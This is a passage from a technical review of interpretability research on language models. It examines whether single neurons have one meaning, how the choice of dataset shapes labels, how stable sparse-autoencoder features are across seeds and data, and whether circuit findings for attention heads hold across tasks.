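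Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. If 90 percent of poles have one job each and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of neurons have one job at each pole. Even those neurons may have two jobs, for instance if the positive pole responds to contracts and the negative pole to recipes. Mowshowitz also concludes that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable.

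Cammarata concedes in a footnote that the share depends on what counts as one thing and on how many of the weak activations are considered. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to Trump's associates. He estimates that another 7 percent or so of Qwen's poles have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He included the numbers because early readers wanted a number, but he advises against relying on them too much.

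### How loose can "one meaning" be?

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely. He also thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. An OpenAI employee suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history.

Whether the "iy" neuron passes depends on the standard, even if everyone agrees on the facts about it. It passes if a neuron may have a main function and related secondary ones. It fails if a single short description has to cover everything that strongly activates it, because "text containing 'iy'" leaves out "do it yourself", and "home improvement" leaves out most words with "iy".

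Longer descriptions make the standard even looser. Another of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive alternative. That description may be right, but a description with enough clauses can cover many texts that have little in common, so its length matters as well as how well it fits the texts.

Cammarata replies in effect that the count matters less than why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for studying how networks learn, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to use the label, because knowing that a neuron's triggers are somehow related doesn't tell them what the next trigger will be. Nanda's second worry, as the Hindustan Times article reports it, is that correctly explaining part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. For example, a neuron for pointed objects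 might do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

### What the strongest examples leave out

People misread 4e:55 by seeing two meanings where there was arguably one. Bolukbasi and colleagues exposed the opposite mistake in 2021. Annotators saw one clear meaning in a BERT direction when they looked at a single collection of texts, but that meaning did not hold in the other collections.

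Both mistakes can come from the same procedure. The top examples depend on the collection as well as on the neuron, since a search can only return what the collection contains. Suppose that a neuron responds to V shapes and nothing else, and that three people look for its strongest examples in different sets of pictures:

| Pictures searched | Strongest examples | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Pets and vehicles | Cat faces, fronts of cars | An arbitrary mixture |
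| Fires and candles | Pointed flames | Fire |
| Line drawings | Corners, arrowheads, the letter V | V shapes |

In the first set, the pictures vary so much that the objects are easier to notice than the shape. In the second, every picture shows a fire, so "fire" fits all the examples even though the neuron would ignore a round glow. The person who chose "fire" would also be more confident, because no picture in the set contradicts that label.

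Ranking passages by activation strength can also hide some of a neuron's triggers. If a neuron's activation reaches 9 on chemistry and 6 on legal contracts, the top 20 passages will all be about chemistry as long as the collection has 20 of them. In a collection of court documents, the top 20 will all be contracts. Each label then describes one real trigger and misses the other. Because this neuron has both triggers, the BERT result is compatible both with directions that mix unrelated properties and with directions that have a broader theme no single collection reveals. Telling these apart requires writing a description from one collection and testing whether it predicts activations in another.

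*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the dependence on datasets as one reason researchers turned from neurons to learned features. The problem remains, because people and language models usually label SAE features from the examples that activate them most strongly, too.

### Labels written by machines

Language models now write most neuron labels because there are too many neurons for people to label. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automatic tests.

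A description can do well on such tests and still miss what a neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in layer 28 of this model adds the token "John" to the output, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its effect is the same in both cases. Choi and colleagues' description covers when the neuron activates and does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap therefore examine both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. Both are also needed to distinguish a feature for reading French from one for writing it.

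They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure counts occasions instead of neurons or poles, so it excludes a neuron that contributes different concepts in different texts. The "John" example shows that a single output can serve facts from unrelated subjects, so coherence on one side of a neuron does not imply coherence on the other.

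Other recent work still finds neurons with several meanings. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, argue that methods that label a neuron in a single pass miss these multiple meanings. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into narrower subunits and gives three examples from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. Neuron 139 responds to web styling and conversational prose, neuron 331 to chemistry, biology and software, and neuron 543 to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The descriptions of these neurons scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93 in an automatic test.

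The last score is close to the maximum even though the neuron responds to both formulas and ordinary prose, so a high score evidently doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning. The subunits don't clearly show that a neuron has several meanings, either. *DUNE* divides neuron 543 into 24 subunits, but a method that splits neurons will find narrower patterns inside a coherent neuron too. For example, it could divide a V-shape detector into cats, cars and flames. Cammarata also expects larger models to have narrower neurons, so a model with 270 million parameters is not a strong test of his claim.

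### Descriptions that have to predict

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses tests that a neuron's description can fail, rather than judging whether the neuron appears to represent one thing. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. To check which activations matter, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero in every pass. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The affected neurons change from one text to the next, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92 percent of its neurons.

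The result gives some support to labels based on strong activations, since weak ones contribute little on average. The paper attributes most of a neuron's influence to activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Over a million tokens, that would be 30,000 activations at each end, but a researcher who reads the top 20 sees only a tiny and unusual part of them.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use it, and grouped its activations by these connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. Modes depend on how the model processes inputs, so inputs that look unrelated can share a mode and inputs that look similar can belong to different ones. This is a better criterion than a reader's sense of what is related, though someone still has to decide how different two sets of connections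 must be to count as separate modes.

AI agents wrote the descriptions, and the researchers tested them in several ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95 percent accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- Predicted activations replaced the real ones where the neuron was highly active. They undid 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
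- Agents wrote new text from the description. It activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easier than it sounds, because a label that is much too broad can still separate a neuron's passages from random ones, as "animals" would for a neuron that responds to cats. Accuracy is also misleading when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the judge will flag about 51 passages per 1,000, only one of them correctly. Near misses, like the Doberman for 4e:55, would be more informative than random text.

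The second test is harder because it requires the right strength at each token. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best achievable replacement would recover 0.008 of it. A score of 73 percent then means the description recovered about 0.006. That score is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what a neuron does when it is highly active. The third test shows that a description includes something that activates the neuron, but not that it includes everything that does.

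The paper concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Its appendix describes a neuron for Colorado that also responds, rarely, to tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for 1 in 1,000 of the neuron's strong activations, someone who read 100 of them at random would have a 90 percent chance of missing the tornadoes.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on unusual text: patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause odd behavior, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The lesson of the BERT experiment applies to much larger collections too, since even ten billion tokens of ordinary text may contain very little of what a safety researcher most wants to predict.

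An imperfect label is good enough for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions, their outputs and the passages that activated them most strongly, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

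### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons can also be useful parts of a circuit whether or not each has a single meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how many neurons and how many SAE features it takes to account for a behavior. Researchers had generally expected to need many more neurons than features, because superposition would spread each feature over many neurons.

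About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice on subject-verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes these neuron circuits as comparable in sparsity and faithfulness to circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues found them with relevance patching, the attribution method whose circuits overlapped little with those of EAP-IG in Li and Subramani's comparison. They also traced a task in which the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

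A circuit made of neurons has the practical advantage that the model itself computes every value in it. An SAE only approximates the activations, which leaves an error that researchers must either include in the circuit or ignore. But a circuit can be sparse without each of its neurons having a single meaning. A set of 100 neurons could control agreement even if each also responded to several other things, because those things would be absent from the sentences used to test agreement. Sparsity also doesn't show whether the same neurons control agreement on other prompts.

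*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with another kind of learned dictionary, the transcoder, which is trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input using a few active features at a time. Many transcoder features closely matched single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions and the same pattern of activation. The most active neurons were also about as easy to interpret as the transcoder's features. The remaining features included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron matched, but those features varied from one training seed to the next.

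## Feature dictionaries trained again on new data or with a new seed

Neurons are part of a model, so everyone who studies that model has the same ones to explain. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are learned in a separate training run, and a run with different data or a different random seed may produce different features. This uncertainty applies to the best-known SAE feature, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported it in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

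### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The bridge feature is in the largest SAE, and nearly all of the feature's strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It was also the most active feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the SAE was trained only on text.

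Anthropic's researchers tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature by clamping it, which means holding its activation at a fixed value whatever the input. When they clamped it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version of the model with the feature turned up, which the public could use for 24 hours. This version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story.

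The model's answers confirm that later layers respond to the direction as expected, though ten times the maximum activation is far outside the normal range. The label is also less exact than the demonstration suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports weak activations on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments, and argues that the strongest activations influence the model's behavior most. Both points can be true if weak activations far outnumber strong ones.

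These results don't show whether another dictionary would contain the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because Templeton and colleagues describe only one SAE of each size and had no second run to compare. Their smallest dictionary has a feature that responds to the bridge along with the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and other tourist attractions, so a dictionary can also represent the bridge with a broader feature.

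### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. The SAEs were trained on the same language model and saw the same data in the same order, whereas the experiments on attention heads retrained the language model itself.

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their features first. Paulo and Belrose used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and looked for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Suppose feature a₁ has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with b₁ and b₂, and a₂ has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. Both a₁ and a₂ are closest to b₁, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives a total of 1.6, against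 1.0 for the alternative, so they would use the first pairing.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired features once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

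By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160m, shared 42 percent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 percent. Random directions in spaces with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so chance does not explain these matches. But if the SAEs recovered the features the model actually uses, the figures should be close to 100 percent.

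The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and was still about 35 percent with nine SAEs. Some of these features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in an automatic test. The feature matched to it under another seed had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different description. Features that recurred had better descriptions on average, but a feature with a good description may still not recur.

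Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. The older ReLU SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations, were more stable than the newer TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each token. The bridge feature comes from an SAE of the older kind, which makes it more likely to reappear after retraining, but its dictionary is about 250 times as large as the ones for Llama, which makes it less likely.

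### What the unstable features contribute

Whether this instability is a serious problem depends on which features fail to return. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they computed

p = (number of other SAEs with a direction at a cosine of 0.7 or more) / 95.

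A feature counts as stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if p is at most 0.05. About 52 percent of the features were stable and 10 percent were unstable.

The average p was about 0.75, much higher than the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia-160m. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, a more lenient test, and studied a different model and a different part of the network. They also let several features share a partner, but this made almost no difference. The share of features that reappear is therefore not a fixed property of SAEs, and figures from different studies are hard to compare.

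Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by removing some stable features or four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because these are active on fewer tokens, 0.18 percent on average compared with 0.44 percent for stable features. Removing stable features did much more damage to both the SAE's reconstruction and the language model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" occurred in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions and in 11 percent of those for stable features.

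This makes the instability less worrying for anyone who uses the whole dictionary, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to use one particular feature. The measurements are averages over ordinary text, and a feature that is active on one token in a million barely affects them, even if it matters a great deal on that token.

### Two dictionaries for the same plane

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of the unstable features concentrate in a part of the activation space, and that the part found with one seed also accounts well for the unstable features found with another. Two dictionaries can therefore cover the same region but divide it into different features.

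A plane is enough to show how. Dictionary A has three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, and dictionary B has the same three turned by 60 degrees:

- A: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)
- B: b₁ = (0.5, 0.87), b₂ = (−1, 0), b₃ = (0.5, −0.87)

SAE activations can't be negative, but either dictionary can still produce every point in the plane with at most two active features:

| Activation | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
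|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2a₁ | 2b₁ + 2b₃ |
| (1, 1.73) | 2a₁ + 2a₂ | 2b₁ |
| (3, 1.73) | 4a₁ + 2a₂ | 4b₁ + 2b₃ |

The cosine between any direction in A and its nearest neighbor in B is 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries share no features, even though they span the same plane. If most activations lay along a₁, a₂ and a₃, A would need fewer active features, so training should favor it. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither dictionary is better, and which one training produces depends on the seed.

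Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but features in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time.

The experiment shows that a crowded subspace can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show this is the cause in GPT-2. The subspace in GPT-2 also has far more dimensions than a plane. By their measure, the unstable features occupy about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones. Even a random subspace with 60 percent of the dimensions would capture about 60 percent of an average vector's squared length, so some agreement between seeds is expected.

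### More data, the same scores, different features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They tested four kinds of SAE on three language models. They trained each SAE on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared it with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's matching procedure. For Gemma 2 2B, they found the following (BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch instead of per token):

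| Training activations | Same partner by encoder and decoder, BatchTopK | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

The scores for usefulness hardly changed over the same range. One of them, loss recovered, measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 1 means nothing is lost, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero. After 5 million activations, the BatchTopK SAEs averaged only 0.007 below the reference. Other scores rose and fell without a clear trend, and some were better with less data. In one comparison on Qwen3-8B, detecting a concept from a single feature was 70 percent accurate after 5 million activations and 67 percent after 500 million.

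A score such as loss recovered depends on the features' combined output, so dictionaries A and B above, which reconstruct the same points, would get the same score. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data will make two dictionaries converge if, among other conditions, there is only one best set of features and training finds it. The plane example has more than one best set, so more data would not help there.

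The same-partner figures in the table are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because a feature can have the same partner by both criteria even when the two features are not alike. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small run responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

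The 29 percent may also overstate how many features would reappear with a new seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, the comparison measures only the effect of the amount of data, and also changing the seed would probably lower the overlap.

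The selection of activations matters too. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling at random, automatic descriptions of the features scored higher in 79 percent of comparisons, but the SAEs reconstructed the model's ordinary activations less well. Someone who judged the SAEs only by their descriptions would have preferred the ones with worse reconstruction.

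### The training text decides which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues looked at what determines whether a concept has a feature of its own. They took 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods each, and checked whether each dictionary had a feature for them. Concepts that the training text mentions often nearly always had one, and rare concepts usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was slightly below

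1 / (number of features in use).

About 12 million features in the largest dictionary were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept therefore had to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of being represented by a feature. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features to have the same chance.

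A model can have a concept even when the dictionary has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. The model may represent the others through combinations of features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for New York State, which together would identify New York City.

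Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Claude's training text, so they could not tell which of the two frequencies matters. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* varies the SAE's text separately. It compares SAEs trained on the same layer with different datasets, seeds and other settings, and finds that the choice of dataset changes the set of features most. The seed has a smaller effect, especially in small dictionaries. A Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably return in a dictionary trained on similar web text, but it would be much less likely to appear in one of the same size trained on mathematics papers, even with the same language model.

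This also limits what agreement between seeds can prove. If every SAE in a comparison was trained on the same text, a feature may recur because of that text.

### When a feature splits or goes silent

A concept can also split into several features in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. The 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million-feature dictionary has two, and the 34-million-feature dictionary has eleven, each for something more specific. Splitting makes the phrase "the San Francisco feature" ambiguous, but it need not mislead anyone, because the features are close together in the activation space and researchers can look for all of them.

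Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that appears to detect words beginning with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short". The dictionary's separate feature for the word "short" also supplies the information about its first letter.

The penalty that keeps activations sparse explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular, and suppose that the activation for the word "short" is s + t. An SAE could represent it in two ways:

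| | Active features | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | s and t | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| With absorption | (s + t)/√2 | √2 | 1.41λ |

Reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, but absorption has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favors it. Absorption requires one property to always come with the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for the word can include the letter without introducing errors. In an artificial example with four features, Chanin and colleagues found no absorption when the features occurred independently, but it appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

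They confirmed the explanation in Gemma by ablation. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. Removing the feature had no significant effect after they took the component for the letter out of its direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

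An absorbed feature can pass the usual checks. The S feature's strongest activations are all on words that begin with S, so looking at them doesn't show which S words the feature misses. The averages used to find a feature for French text would also look fine if the feature failed to activate on a few common words. Such a gap could be serious in a feature meant to detect deception.

Absorption probably isn't the main reason that dictionaries trained with different seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training makes absorption more common, but in their experiments longer training made the dictionaries more alike. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test may not work well on MLP blocks.

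### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a language model must have learned anything for its features to get good scores on the usual metrics. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which left the models unable to predict text. They then trained SAEs on the models' activations, had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, and measured how well each description predicted which tokens activate its feature.

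In the largest model, descriptions of features from the random networks did about as well as those from the trained network, and reconstruction measures were often similar. In small models, the trained network had a clearer advantage.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that helps explain this result, in which they gave each token in the trained model a new random embedding every time it occurred. The descriptions then predicted activations about as well as chance. In the random networks, a token's embedding is always the same, so every occurrence of "river" starts from the same vector. Even random layers may preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find a "river" feature, which is easy to describe and predict. Consistent with this, the random networks' features mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, while the trained models' features were less tied to particular tokens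 in later layers.

Heap and colleagues accept that some SAE features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but argue that researchers can't tell from a high average score which ones do. They recommend routinely running the same analysis on a randomized model and developing measures of how abstract a feature is.

Retraining an SAE can reveal a difference between trained and randomly initialized networks that description scores can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the features could still get high scores for their descriptions.

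### Attempts at more stable features

One simple remedy is to penalize large weights in the SAE as well as large activations. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added

λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

to the loss, where W_enc and W_dec contain the encoder and decoder vectors. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds. Among features still in use, the share that recurred across seeds rose from less than 2 percent to about 35 percent.

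However, the penalty left most of the features unused. In the setting Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely, about 1,700 remained in use, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar features, but they leave that comparison to future work.

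They also tested steering, which succeeded in 6.3 percent of attempts without the penalty and 13.0 percent with it. But they could only test features that had a valid description. All 300 features sampled without the penalty had one, while 115 of the 300 sampled with it did not. If steering with those 115 had always failed, the success rate with the penalty would have been 8 percent.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but that training made some of the chosen features less stable again. The method also requires several SAEs instead of one. It favors features that appear with every seed, so it would leave out directions like those in the plane, where only the region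 is the same across seeds.

Another response is to stop treating single directions as the unit of analysis. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* argues that models represent many concepts along curves or surfaces, and that an SAE feature covers only a piece of one. Suppose, for example, that descriptions of temperature lie on a quarter circle, with freezing at (1, 0), mild at (0.71, 0.71) and very hot at (0, 1). Projecting onto the mild direction gives 0.71 for both freezing and very hot, so that direction can't distinguish them. Projecting onto the freezing direction gives 0.71 for mild and 0 for very hot, which separates them but doesn't show that the points form a curve. One seed might produce features for cold and hot, and another for cool and warm, without either being wrong.

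Goodfire trained SAEs on artificial shapes such as spheres and rings, and varied how many features could be active at once. Some SAEs had a separate feature for each point on a shape, while others used a few features as coordinates for the whole shape. SAEs trained on language models fell in between, with features that covered overlapping regions of different sizes. In one case, a feature labeled as cold weather was active at one end of a temperature curve and a feature labeled as extreme heat was active at the other. Both labels were accurate, but neither showed that the features belong to the same scale.

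To recover such shapes, Goodfire groups features whose activations are statistically dependent and examines the space that each group spans. The method found several curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B. It starts from an existing dictionary, so it can't recover a concept that was too rare in the SAE's training text to get any features. A few successful examples also don't show how often the method fails or whether a new seed would lead to the same groups. Goodfire doesn't consider this the most efficient approach and is developing new architectures to find the shapes directly.

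## Whether a head's role holds beyond the task it was found on

Unlike an SAE feature, an attention head doesn't depend on a separate training run, but its label usually comes from a single task. L13H7 in Gemma 2B is said to carry the number of the subject because Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied it while the model was choosing between verbs. L10H7 in GPT-2 small was called a "negative name mover" until McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text. One way to check how far such labels extend is to test whether the same components matter for other examples of the task, and whether they matter just as much for other tasks.

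### Components that turn up for every task

Li and Subramani asked both questions about six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the Mary and John task, questions about the colors of objects in a short passage, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. They used five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block with EAP-IG and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit, C_i. The task's circuit, S, contains the components that appear in at least half of the C_i.

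They call a circuit consistent if its components recur from one example to the next, and measure this by

reuse = (1/n) Σ_i |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|.

If an example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in S, that example contributes 0.875. A circuit is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. With Δ(A, B) for the drop in accuracy on task A when the circuit for task B is set to zero,

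specificity gap = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks B.

If removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, the second attribution method, and with circuits made of single MLP neurons.

| Circuit made of | Method | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap |
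|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components stay similar from example to example, but removing a task's own circuit does hardly more damage than removing another task's. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their task, but share few neurons from one example to the next. The pattern was the same when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

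The component figures partly reflect the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of them and 208 heads, and EAP-IG ranks the blocks far above the heads. On addition, an average circuit contained 23.7 blocks and 0.3 heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 share at least 22, so high reuse and overlap between tasks are unavoidable here. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads make up half to three-quarters of each circuit, and the average gap was still at most 2.7 points. But the MLP blocks could cause most of the damage in those models too, so the result is weaker evidence about heads than about whole circuits.

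The few heads that all six tasks share are more informative. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits share 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head, L15H18, puts 47 percent of its attention on the names in the Mary and John task, 47 percent on the truth values in logical expressions, and 34 percent on the digits in addition. Someone who had studied only the Mary and John task could easily have called it a name head. Li and Subramani looked only at its attention, so what it copies is unknown.

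For each pair of tasks, the researchers also removed only the components that one circuit had and the other lacked. For five of the six tasks, removing a task's exclusive components either harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself or had little effect. The exception was addition, where removing them eliminated 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 percent of its accuracy on the other tasks.

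Neuron reuse may be low partly because the circuits include so many neurons. Ten percent of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000 per example, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 to control subject-verb agreement. Many of the 24,000 probably contribute little, and there is no reason to expect those to recur. But this can't be the whole explanation, because neuron reuse stayed far below component reuse at every circuit size, down to the top 1 percent.

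SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. On the Mary and John task, where reuse was low, removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. A search for shared features would therefore find the template but miss the features that select the name.

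### What "the circuit for a task" refers to

The two attribution methods often disagree about which components belong in a circuit. Their overlap on the same task was 0.23, which would mean about 7 shared components if each list had 20. EAP-IG's overlap between two different tasks was 0.56, which would mean about 14. Relevance patching's circuits differ more between tasks, but their overlap for two different tasks, about 0.38, was still higher than the overlap between the two methods on the same task.

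Such disagreement could mean that the model has two good circuits or that one method has found a bad one. Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing random components of the same kinds from outside it. Removing relevance patching's component circuits reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing the random sets, by an average of 11 percent of the model's original accuracy. For EAP-IG the difference was 56 percent, but this is probably too high, since a circuit that contains nearly all the MLP blocks leaves too few outside it for a fair comparison. EAP-IG also did badly on the copying task that Makou and colleagues used, where its circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy of Pythia models above 160 million parameters. Circuits of the same size found with ACDC recovered 79 to 99 percent.

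Smaller choices within a method also affect which circuit is found. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analyzed the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the type of ablation, the score and the cutoff for including an edge. About half (7,561) produced a circuit. The median overlap between two of these circuits was 0.04. Most of the activity was in the early layers in 48 percent of the circuits and in the late layers in 44 percent.

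The overlap figure overstates the problem because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies inside a 10,000-edge one, their overlap is only 0.001. Among circuits of the same size, pairs differed on the layers 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about the model, but two analysts using defensible settings would still often reach different conclusions about which layers perform the task.

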